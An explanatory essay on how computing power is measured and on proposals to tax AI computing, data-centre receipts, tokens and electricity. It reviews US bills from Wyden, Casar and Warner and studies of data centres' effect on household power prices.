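# Compute taxes and hardware controls as AI policy if scaling slows

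## How computing power is measured, and three ways scaling can slow

Governments can regulate what an AI model does, for example by making developers test new models. They can also target the electricity, chips and data centres used to build and run models, for example by taxing a data centre's electricity or requiring a licence to export powerful chips. For more than a decade, developers have improved their models largely by using more computing to build them, a practice known as scaling. One claim is that if scaling slows, policy debate will move towards these physical inputs, through taxes on computing and controls on specialised hardware. Both kinds of measure were already advancing in 2026 while AI kept getting more capable, so a slowdown can't be the only thing driving them. Judging the claim requires a few units of measurement, some history of chip design, and a distinction between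 three meanings of "slow".

### Training, inference and the FLOP

*Compute* means the calculation that chips do to train or run AI, and also the hardware capacity to do it. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, and the chip's rate to the car's speed. Confusingly, the industry writes the rate as "FLOPS", so "989 teraFLOPS" on a data sheet means 989 trillion operations per second.

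Training compute is the calculation used to build a model. Chips process an enormous amount of text and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference compute is the calculation done each time someone uses the finished model. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for a single inference. At that rate, OpenAI would have to run the model a trillion times for inference to use as much compute as training. A service with hundreds of millions of users can reach that number, and Pistillo and colleagues note that inference at scale can exceed training by several orders of magnitude. A measure that counts only training can therefore leave out most of the compute a popular product uses.

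There is no agreed way to count training compute, so careful estimates for the same model can differ. Most estimates cover only the final large training run and leave out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act counts more, including the compute used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower task).

### Watts, kilowatt-hours and heat

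A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, and a kilowatt-hour is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour. Nvidia rates its H100 AI chip at up to 700 watts, so at full power the chip uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour and about 6,100 in a year.

Performance per watt links the two sets of units. The H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt on 16-bit numbers, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a data note from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. A watt is one joule per second, so this equals 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule. At that rate, repeating GPT-3's training run on H100s would take at least about 60,000 kilowatt-hours. The real figure would be higher because chips rarely sustain their peak speed and because networking and cooling equipment also need power.

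Nearly all of this energy leaves the chip as heat (Burns, 2024, *Putting Speed Limits on Silicon Chips*). The chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, and the signals that carry the answer out hold a negligible share. As electrons move through the chip, they make the surrounding atoms vibrate, and that vibration is heat. An H100 at full load therefore warms a room about as much as a 700-watt heater would, and a data centre with 100,000 of them has to remove 70 megawatts of heat from the chips alone. This is why manufacturers call a chip's maximum power its "thermal design power". The amount of heat that the packaging and cooling can remove limits how hard the chip can work.

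### Total processing performance

Chips are hard to compare by FLOP/s because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. A chip can store a number in 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits, and shorter numbers take less circuitry to process, so the same chip does more operations per second on them. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits.

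US export regulators get around this by multiplying speed by bit length. The definition of total processing performance, or TPP, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for a multiply-accumulate step, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. AI models consist mostly of this step repeated. By industry convention it counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the data sheet. The bureau adds up the results for every processing unit on the chip and, if different bit lengths give different answers, takes the highest. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with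 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or with 600 trillion at 8 bits.

Working out the H100's score involves one trap. Nvidia's specifications list 1,979 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, which is twice the figure above. That number assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips calculations involving zeros, and the US formula counts only calculations without it. The cloud company Spheron gives both numbers side by side, 989 without sparsity and 1,979 with it. So:

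989 × 16 = 15,824

or about 15,800. The 8-bit speed gives practically the same score, since halving the bit length doubles the rate. A press account offers a rough check: Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reported a proposed cap of 790 million TPP as equivalent to nearly 50,000 H100s, which comes to 15,800 each. For a newer chip in Nvidia's Blackwell line, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, gives 2,500 teraFLOPS at 16 bits, for a TPP of 40,000.

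TPP is a good way to write a legal limit, which is how the US government uses it, but it is a rough guide to a chip's practical performance because it ignores memory and the links between chips. Both matter a great deal when a model serves users. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times over the year to November 2026, as measured by an index that takes memory and communication into account. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the same period.

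### Dennard scaling and the turn to specialised chips

For about thirty years, chipmakers made chips faster without increasing their power use. They could do this because of Dennard scaling, a relationship that the engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out in 1974. As transistors shrank, each one needed proportionally less power, so a square millimetre of silicon drew the same power however many transistors it held.

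A transistor's switching power is proportional to its capacitance (roughly, how much charge it has to move) times the square of its voltage times how often it switches. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (González, 2018) describes a recipe in which each new generation of chips shrinks the transistor's dimensions by 30 percent and cuts its voltage by 30 percent. Capacitance then falls to 0.7 of its old value, the square of the voltage falls to 0.49, and the transistor can switch 1.43 times as often, so each transistor uses 0.49 of the power it used before. A new chip of the same area therefore has twice as many transistors and runs 43 percent faster while drawing the same total power.

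Voltage fell by only about 15 percent per generation instead of 30, because a transistor working at very low voltage leaks current even when it is off. At that rate, each transistor uses 0.72 of its former power, so a chip with twice as many of them draws nearly 50 percent more power per square millimetre every generation. By the early 1990s, González notes, processors had passed the power density of a hot plate's heating coil. Nearly all of that increase disappears if designers stop raising the switching speed, which they more or less did in the early 2000s. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) recounts that one manufacturer abandoned a 4 gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling.

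Sources date the end of Dennard scaling differently. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* puts the breakdown around 2004, while Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, write that it slowed sharply from 2007 and was almost gone by 2012. According to Hennessy and Patterson, designers then put several processor cores on one chip, but this helped less than they had hoped because most programs contain steps that must run one after another. If such steps make up just 1 percent of a program, 64 cores run it less than 40 times as fast as one core, while drawing about 64 times the power. Chips also began to switch off parts of themselves to avoid overheating, which engineers call "dark silicon". Yearly gains in the speed of general-purpose processors fell from 52 percent in the late 1980s and 1990s to about 3 percent.

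Once heat limits a chip, getting more work out of it means using less energy per operation. General-purpose processors use much of their energy predicting which instruction comes next and keeping copies of data nearby in case a program needs them. A specialised chip, designed for a narrow set of tasks, can drop most of the hardware that does this. It can apply one instruction to thousands of numbers at once, move data along routes that software sets in advance, and use lower-precision numbers where they are accurate enough. It works best with programming languages built for its task, which make clear which calculations can run in parallel.

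Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in service since 2015, shows the gains from specialization. It performed 65,536 multiply-accumulate steps in every clock cycle. On Google's own inference work, it ran 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor on less than half the power, making it more than 80 times as energy-efficient, according to Hennessy and Patterson. Specialized chips give up flexibility to different degrees. Nvidia's graphics processors, which began as hardware for video games, keep a good deal of it, while Google's later Tensor chips and Amazon's Trainium are designed more narrowly for AI. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all such chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a fact with clear uses for policy.

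### What scaling laws describe

Scaling laws are regularities that researchers have measured between the resources that go into a model and how well the model performs. In plain words, if a developer trains a model with more compute, and increases its size and its training data to match, the model makes fewer errors in predicting text, and the improvement follows a smooth, predictable curve. The curve has roughly this form:

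error = floor + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements, and the floor is the error that no amount of compute removes. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute cuts the removable error by 11 percent, and another tenfold increase cuts what remains by 11 percent again. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, since each further 11 percent cut takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Developers have kept scaling up because they judged the results worth the money. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024.

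Scaling laws describe a model's prediction error, but they are much less informative about which tasks the model will be able to do. Pistillo and colleagues note that capabilities sometimes arrive in surprising leaps. Models can also improve through better algorithms, which can reach the same performance with less compute.

### Three kinds of slowdown

A **returns slowdown** happens when each further increase in compute improves models less than before. Scaling laws already include diminishing returns, so the fair comparison is between equal multiples of compute. In the example above, a returns slowdown would mean that the next tenfold increase removed 5 percent of the remaining error, where the last one had removed 11. This could happen even if chips, electricity and money were all available.

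In an **input slowdown**, the compute used for AI grows more slowly because money, power, chips or permits run short. Growth can slow and still be very fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than during the 2023 surge but still a doubling every nine months. A shortage may not have caused this change, since a surge can also end without one.

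A **chip-efficiency slowdown** means that new chips improve less in performance per watt or per dollar. Burns reports that Koomey's law, the long-run trend in calculations per kilowatt-hour, slowed from a doubling every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009 to one every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. Annual improvement fell from about 55 percent to about 35 percent. The later rate is close to the 34 percent a year that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for the largest AI machines between 2019 and 2025.

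Estimates differ on how much more energy-efficient chips can become. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum for conventional silicon at around 100 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation, only about seven times better than an H100. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a limit about 200 times better than an H100 for 16-bit numbers. The source for GATE's limit attaches wide uncertainty to it, and the two papers may define "operation" differently.

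The three kinds of slowdown can occur separately, because the growth of compute has several sources. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40 percent of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33 percent from running them for longer and 27 percent from better chips. If total growth is 4.5 times a year and these shares combine by multiplication, better chips contribute a factor of about 1.5. If chips stopped improving, training compute would still triple every year, as long as developers could pay for the extra chips and longer runs. A shortage of transformers or permits could also keep new data centres from opening while returns from training held steady. And returns from training could weaken while chips kept improving and money stayed plentiful, in which case developers might well use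 the compute for inference instead.

One kind of slowdown can lead to another. A data centre with a fixed grid connection can add computing only by replacing its chips with more efficient ones. At efficiency gains of 35 percent a year, its capacity takes a little over two years to double. If chip efficiency stalled as well, its capacity would stop growing until someone built another power line.

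## The case for taxing AI computing to raise public revenue

Several members of the US Congress now want to tax operations, chips and data centres, all of which a tax authority can count. Supporters argue that governments raise much of their money from taxes on wages, and that AI may shift income from workers to the people who own chips, software and shares. They see computing as a practical thing to tax because it can be counted and a handful of companies do most of it. The proceeds would replace lost wage taxes or help people whose jobs disappear. A *compute tax* is any tax based on computing, whether it counts operations, data-centre receipts, electricity or tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write).

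People disagree both about what AI will do to public revenue and about what governments should tax in response. Someone can believe that AI will shrink the wage-tax base and still think governments should tax profits or spending rather than compute.

### When AI replaces a paid worker

Suppose a US company employs someone on $60,000 a year. Together they pay about $9,200 in payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and Medicare, and a single worker with no children pays roughly $5,000 more in federal income tax. If the company replaces the worker with an AI service that costs $30,000 a year, its profit rises by about $35,000. At the 21 percent corporate rate, the government collects about $7,300 on that, roughly half of what it collected before. It will also collect some tax on the AI provider's profits and on shareholders' dividends, but it could collect less from the company if the company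 passes the saving on to its customers or books the profit in another country.

AI companies are well placed to move profits. In *Position*, a conference paper that argues for token taxes, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note that a multinational can transfer its digital assets to an affiliate in a low-tax country. They add that governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital to encourage innovation, which made more sense before capital could do the work of labour. Senator Elizabeth Warren makes the same complaint about the US tax code, which she describes as "a tax penalty for hiring human beings" (quoted in Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*).

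The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have put the problem into a formula, which Irwin and colleagues reproduce. The most that a government can collect from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP, is:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of national income that goes to capital, so 1 − α is the share that goes to workers. ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. I use 0.5 for ε purely as an illustration. If capital receives 40 percent of income, the ceiling on labour tax revenue is 0.6 / 1.3, or 46 percent of GDP. The ceiling drops to 26 percent if capital's share rises to 70 percent, and to below 10 percent if it rises to 90. No real government taxes labour up to this ceiling, but as workers' share of income goes to zero, so does the revenue that any tax on their work can raise.

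The formula gives the ceiling as a share of GDP, but governments spend dollars. In the example above, an economy that grew by 77 percent while capital's share rose from 40 to 70 percent would keep the same ceiling in dollars. Whether AI hurts the public finances therefore depends on whether growth is large enough to offset the shift away from wages. One attempt to model this suggests it would be. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* reports that the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner compared several futures for the US budget, from broad prosperity to a wave of automation that displaces millions of workers while the gains go to a wealthy few. AI improved the budget in every one, cutting projected federal debt three decades from now by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP.

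Debt still rises sharply in these scenarios, but the result counts against the claim that AI will deprive the US government of revenue. A narrower argument about distribution remains, which is that people who lose their jobs will need support, and the income that could pay for it will belong to people who owe relatively little tax on it. This argument is also a forecast. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, from October 2026, reports that economists had not yet seen AI displace workers on a large scale, and that most AI-related layoffs were in the technology industry.

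The economists Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas make a different argument. Workers who lose their jobs stop spending, and the employer who fires them bears only a small part of the lost sales. Suppose the worker above spent $50,000 a year, spread evenly over 100 companies. The employer saves about $35,000 by automating the job and loses $500 in sales, while the other 99 companies lose $49,500 between them. Each company has good reason to automate, but if they all do, they can all end up with fewer customers. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a tax on automation can fix this. The problem arises only if the people who gain from automation spend less of the money than the workers did, which is plausible if the gains go mostly to rich shareholders.

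A corrective tax makes an actor pay for harm its activity causes others, so it can be worth having even if it raises little money. A compute tax is a crude version because an AI system that helps a hospital read more scans may use the same chips as one that replaces the people reading them, and the tax would apply to both.

Irwin and colleagues also worry that governments funded by AI might neglect their citizens, as some oil-funded governments do, because they wouldn't depend on their citizens' work. They see this as a reason to pass taxes now, while governments still have an incentive to do so. The same worry counts somewhat against their own proposal, since a government funded by a few computing companies would have a reason to please those companies.

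### Why tax computing at all

Korinek and Lockwood start from AI's effect on the economy rather than from computing, and divide that effect into two stages. In the first, workers' share of income falls sharply but humans are still the consumers. The best replacement for wage taxes is then a tax on consumption, which leaves companies free to save and invest. How much of the AI capital itself to take becomes the main question only in the second stage, when AI systems both produce and consume most resources. Irwin and colleagues, who describe this scheme, call the second stage an extreme forecast and leave it aside.

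Andrew Yang, a businessman who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, campaigned on a 10 percent value-added tax to help pay every American adult $1,000 a month. This kind of consumption tax collects the same amount on a product whether people or machines made it, so it keeps raising revenue when wages vanish. It also falls on groceries as much as on AI, and the United States has never had a national value-added tax.

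A compute tax is easier to target because AI needs chips in large buildings with heavy power connections, which are much harder to move or hide than a patent. Irwin and colleagues point out that cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it goes to training or inference. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a white paper by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff that Senator Ron Wyden released in August 2026, puts this year's data-centre spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at roughly $700 billion. A tax authority would need to deal with only a few dozen companies to reach most of this spending.

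*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts its options by who pays, and ten of them fall on data centres. Four kinds of tax base matter most for the bills now in Congress and the debate over them.

The simplest unit to tax is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. An inspector could check it by counting chips and reading logs. But one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can perform about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per hour as an H100, so a flat charge per chip-hour would tax each operation on the H100 about 2.5 times as heavily. A charge per FLOP would remove that gap, but it requires recording how many operations each chip performed, which is harder than checking that it was switched on.

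A token tax applies to the AI product rather than the hardware. The AI company owes it at the time of sale, and the country where the customer lives can collect the tax.

A tax on data-centre receipts takes a percentage of what customers pay for computing. Accountants already record these payments, so nobody needs to inspect chips or models. But some of the biggest AI companies own their data centres and use the computing themselves, so they have no receipts to tax at that stage.

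The last option is to withdraw the tax breaks that data centres get now. This needs no new tax and little new administration. Ramzanali argues that preferential tax policies partly fund the AI boom, which contributes little public revenue. But withdrawing them raises money only while companies are building, and a company that has already bought its chips would pay nothing extra.

### Operations or tokens

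Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to an operations tax, though they concede that an operations tax is easier to audit and that laws such as the EU's AI Act already count training compute in FLOP. They object that FLOP are an unstable measure of the human work AI replaces. Suppose a developer improves a model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half as many operations. The website is worth as much as before and replaces as much human work, but the operations tax halves while the token tax stays the same.

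Suppose a model needs 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write a million tokens, which sell for $3. An operations tax of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would raise 30 cents, as would a 10 percent tax on token sales. If the developer then halved the computation and kept the price at $3, the operations tax would raise 15 cents and the token tax would still raise 30 cents.

| Tax due per million tokens | Before | Half the FLOP, same price | Half the FLOP, half the price |
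|---|---|---|---|
| Operations tax, $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP | 30 cents | 15 cents | 15 cents |
| Token tax, 10 percent of the price | 30 cents | 30 cents | 15 cents |
| Token tax, flat 30 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents | 30 cents |

If the computation halved every year, the operations tax would be down to less than 4 cents after three years, so the basic point is right. But Irwin and colleagues define their tax as a percentage of the price that the provider bills, and AI companies compete on price. When a provider passes its savings on, as in the last column, a percentage tax shrinks along with the operations tax. Only a flat charge per token stays the same, and it takes a larger share of the price as AI gets cheaper, rising from 10 percent to 20 percent in the table. A government therefore has to choose between a tax that shrinks and one that takes a larger share of the price every year, unless usage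 grows fast enough to make up the difference. If customers buy twice as many tokens when the price halves, the percentage tax and the operations tax both raise what they did before.

Tokens are not a steady unit either. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the same sentence gives different counts in different models and languages. Irwin and colleagues don't see the differences between models as a problem, because they expect a tax to push developers towards more efficient tokenizers. But a developer who packs the website's code into 500 longer tokens halves a flat token tax without changing the website's value, much as the other developer halved the operations tax.

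Collecting the tax would be hard as well. AI companies have an incentive to report fewer tokens than they sold, and many models now write long stretches of reasoning that customers never see. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud companies that run the models check the reports, in three stages. The cloud company first compares the reported tokens with its own records, without looking inside the model. If that fails, the government charges a standard rate based on the average number of tokens such a model uses, much as Norway has charged oil companies by a norm. As a last resort, auditors get access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues say the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so for now every audit would have to go to the last stage, which companies will fight hardest. This seems inconsistent with their comparison of different taxes, which rates token taxes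 "high" for auditability. A company that runs a free, downloadable model on its own chips would avoid the cloud company's checks altogether.

The larger difficulty is whom the tax would exempt. Irwin and colleagues follow the logic of a consumption tax and would tax only final use, leaving out AI services that one business sells to another. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid discouraging investment, but businesses are the ones replacing workers. The company that replaced an employee with a $30,000 AI service would pay no token tax on it, while someone using a paid chatbot to plan a holiday would. This doesn't matter in a full consumption tax, because the government taxes whatever the company goes on to sell, but a token tax alone doesn't cover those sales.

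A token tax works well for countries where little AI computing happens. Most countries have no leading AI developer and few advanced chips. If Greece or Argentina relied on taxing AI profits or data centres, it would have little to tax, because the computing happens elsewhere. A tax on tokens sold to Greek and Argentine customers would give both governments a share of the revenue, and a company couldn't avoid it by moving its servers. Irwin and colleagues also suggest combining a FLOP tax, which is easy to enforce, with a token tax, which has wider reach. They note that the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that impose similar taxes on its digital companies, and they propose that groups of countries act together.

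### Senator Wyden's tax on data-centre receipts

The most developed American proposal would take a "low single-digit" percentage of the gross receipts of data-centre operators in the United States, which avoids counting FLOP or tokens. The Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law, proposed this Data Center Public Investment excise tax in a white paper published on 6 August 2026. Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the committee, will chair it from January 2027.

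Gross receipts are all the money a business takes in, before costs. If a data centre takes in $100 and spends $80, a 3 percent tax on gross receipts costs it $3, which is 15 percent of its $20 profit. If it spends $100, it makes no profit but still owes $3. Because deductions don't reduce the tax, it is hard to avoid through accounting, but critics dislike it for the same reason. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the tax could push total taxes above 100 percent of a data centre's profits in some parts of the country.

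The tax would fall on the operator, whoever runs the facility and can sell its services, even if someone else owns the building. The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house computer rooms at companies that don't sell computing, and small local operators that don't sell to a hyperscaler. They would not limit the tax to AI, so a large data centre that stores family photographs would pay on the same terms as one that runs chatbots. This is an advantage for raising revenue, because the tax authority would not have to decide which calculations count as AI, but it weakens the tax's connection with lost wages.

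The hardest design problem is how to tax a company that supplies its own computing. A hyperscaler that runs its own AI service in its own data centre does not bill itself, so there are no receipts from that computing to tax. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff would calculate *deemed minimum gross receipts*: part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, plus the year's rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on this figure or on its actual receipts, whichever is greater.

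The staff haven't settled the formula, so this example is hypothetical. A company spends $5 billion on a data centre and uses it only for its own chatbot. Its deemed receipts each year are a fifth of the assets ($1 billion) plus $300 million of running costs, with a 20 percent margin on both, for a total of $1.56 billion. A 3 percent tax on that is about $47 million. Without the rule, the company would owe nothing. If it sold $2 billion of computing to outside customers instead, it would pay the tax on that $2 billion.

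Only large companies would face this calculation. The white paper's example thresholds are $25 billion of data-centre assets for an operator, or $2 billion a year of spending on data-centre services for a customer. The rule would apply to any data centre where a customer that size uses more than half the services. The staff would also count control that a large company gains through loans and guarantees, without formal ownership. Since actual receipts may be above the minimum one year and below it the next, they are considering a credit so that companies don't overpay over time.

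Data centres from before the boom would get partial relief, in proportion to the share of their assets, measured at original cost, that went into service before 2024. In the white paper's example, a data centre with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 pays 20 percent less tax. The largest companies would get no relief. For others, the relief would shrink and end as they replaced their pre-2024 equipment, because chips don't last long.

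The plan also covers data centres in orbit because Blue Origin and SpaceX have proposed launching enormous numbers of them, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). The tax would apply to any service that an orbital data centre sold to American customers. If its owner claimed that it was a foreign asset, the government would withhold the tax from the customers' payments instead. The white paper is less definite about data centres in foreign countries that serve the American market. The staff say only that these need more thought.

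Wyden released the legislative text on 23 October 2026 as a discussion draft, a version for comment before a bill is formally introduced. A separate worker-support bill released with it, described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), would expand unemployment insurance and pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after losing work to AI. The release presents the tax as a way to fund help for workers, so the proposals link computing to lost wages more through the spending than through the tax itself.

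The October draft still has no rate, so nobody can estimate what the tax would raise. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, lists the rate as "to be determined", with a higher rate for data centres that hyperscalers use. The draft also goes further than the white paper on tax breaks. It would deny data centres immediate deductions for equipment, the research credit, and Opportunity Zone benefits, which cut capital gains tax on investments in designated neighbourhoods. It would also restrict real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and can deduct the dividends they pay to shareholders. The Cato Institute reports that this restriction covers only privately held trusts buying data centres of 25 megawatts or more, so a publicly traded trust could buy the same building and keep the benefit.

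### The Gallego, Casar and Warner proposals

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, would also tax gross receipts, but at 10 percent. That would take half the profit of the data centre above, which has $100 of receipts and $80 of costs. He would also withdraw immediate deductions and Opportunity Zone benefits. The plan is a policy white paper, according to Mayer Brown. It is much harsher than his position in August 2026, when NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* described a proposal to strip tax breaks and make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they cause.

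Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has introduced a bill to tax tokens, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044). It is dated 6 August 2026, the day Wyden's white paper came out. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data and ties the tax rate to the official unemployment rate. The revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, which would pay for jobs in fields such as childcare, education, health care and house building.

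Tying the tax rate to unemployment is a clever way to handle uncertainty about AI's effect on jobs. The tax stays low if AI displaces few workers, and if it displaces many, the money arrives when people need it, without another vote in Congress. But unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. In an ordinary recession, Casar's formula would raise the price of AI services just as companies were cutting back.

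Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced another usage tax in September. According to CBS News, the Make AI Work for Americans Act would combine that tax with a 5 percent tax on digital advertising revenue and a 50 percent tax on excess profits, and put the proceeds into a fund that could pay to retrain workers.

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would stop AI data centres from using bonus depreciation, without creating a new tax. The bill, S. 5054, has been before the Senate since 21 July 2026. Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit over several years, but bonus depreciation lets them deduct it all at once. On $10 billion of chips, an immediate deduction cuts a company's tax by $2.1 billion in the first year. Spreading the deduction equally over five years cuts tax by the same total, at $420 million a year, so the company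 loses only the benefit of having the money early. At 5 percent interest, that benefit is worth about $190 million, or 2 percent of what the chips cost.

This is why the change would raise a modest sum, even though it sounds drastic. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) cites an estimate of $29.9 billion over ten years from the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank. That is about $3 billion a year, while the industry's largest companies are spending $700 billion this year.

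Warner's bill, the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines an AI data centre as one that contains at least one graphics processing unit and uses at least 20 percent of the facility to develop or run AI. A building rated Gold or Platinum under LEED, a private certification scheme for green buildings, would keep the tax break. The bill would also require operators of data centres of 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity and water use every year. It sets aside none of the new revenue for workers.

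None of these proposals has become law. Wyden's is still a draft, Gallego's is a white paper, and the bills from Casar, Kelly and Warner will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Mayer Brown expects members of the new Congress to reintroduce the data-centre tax bills, including Warner's.

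## The case for taxing the electricity that AI uses

An *electricity excise*, a tax on each kilowatt-hour a data centre uses, needs little more than a meter, which the power company has usually installed already. By contrast, a tax on data-centre receipts needs a formula for companies that supply their own computing, and a token tax needs auditors who can check counts that every developer makes differently. Virginia began collecting an electricity excise in 2026, and a member of Congress has drafted one for the whole country.

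Power use is hard to hide because a 1-gigawatt site needs cooling equipment that can shed about a gigawatt of heat. According to WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026), researchers at Harvard used satellite images and industry research to list 403 of the largest American data centres and estimate how much power they used. A company could still build in another state or country, but it can't run a site in Virginia and report the electricity use in Ireland, as it might with profits.

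An electricity excise, like Senator Wyden's receipts tax, needs no legal definition of AI, and it would also fall on data centres that have nothing to do with automation. Taxing them makes sense if the aim is to protect the grid, because a kilowatt-hour strains power lines equally whatever the chips do with it.

### Correcting a harm or raising money

Supporters of an electricity excise want it both to correct for harm and to raise revenue. A corrective tax should equal the harm that each kilowatt-hour does to other people, and it succeeds if data centres respond by using less power. A revenue tax works best if they don't respond, because the government loses revenue on every kilowatt-hour they save.

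Pollution is the clearest harm for a tax to correct. The Harvard researchers estimated that Virginia's large data centres used 21.4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025 and caused 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, or about a third of a kilogram per kilowatt-hour. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne does about $190 of damage, which would justify a tax of around 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for carbon alone. A precise tax would charge less for solar power than for coal power.

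Higher electricity prices are a less straightforward reason for a tax. When new demand pushes up the price of power, households lose money and the owners of existing power plants gain it. In textbook theory this needs no correction, because the higher price encourages investors to build more plants. But households still pay more, and will for years if investors can't get turbines or permits. A government that wants to undo this transfer has to send the tax revenue to the people whose bills rose. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) suggested a similar approach to Senator Wyden. Its proposal would spend part of the revenue on lowering bills for households with low and moderate incomes, and adjust the tax for operators that cut residential rates by at least 1 percent.

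### Do data centres raise household bills?

Studies disagree about whether data centres raise or lower electricity prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024.

A new data centre can lower everyone's electricity bills because much of a household's bill pays for wires and power plants whose cost hardly changes with use. Suppose a power system costs $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents each. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $10 million to supply, the average falls to 8.8 cents.

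Comparing states directly would be misleading, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues instead used a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, because fibre-optic cables tend to follow these roads and data centres tend to follow the cables. They argue that, after allowing for each state's population and economic output, the plan should affect today's electricity prices only through data centres. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of data centres on prices runs from a fall of 12.1 percent to a fall of 1.4 percent.

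The highway map is a weak predictor of where data centres went, though the confidence interval accounts for this. Highways may also affect power prices by attracting certain kinds of industry, which population and output don't fully capture. A simpler comparison of changes within each state found an effect close to zero. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. I read the study as good evidence that data centres did not raise bills much before 2025, and weaker evidence that they lowered them. The researchers warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect.

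Scalera, Bosetti and Pecci (2026), in *Large-Load Electricity Customers and Spillovers on Household Prices*, found the opposite. They matched data centres to the territories of individual utilities in the years since the AI boom began. To estimate the causal effect, they combined the national surge in investment with the location of fibre-optic cables before the boom. One hyperscale site raised local electricity prices by 4 percent, and ten data centres raised them by 13 percent, with larger increases for households than for businesses. Their study covers a later period and smaller areas, and either difference could explain much of the disagreement.

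The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared New Jersey ZIP codes and found increases of only $0.90 to $1.84 a month in its stricter tests, neither statistically significant. This method would miss any increase across the whole region, because the ZIP codes without data centres would pay it too.

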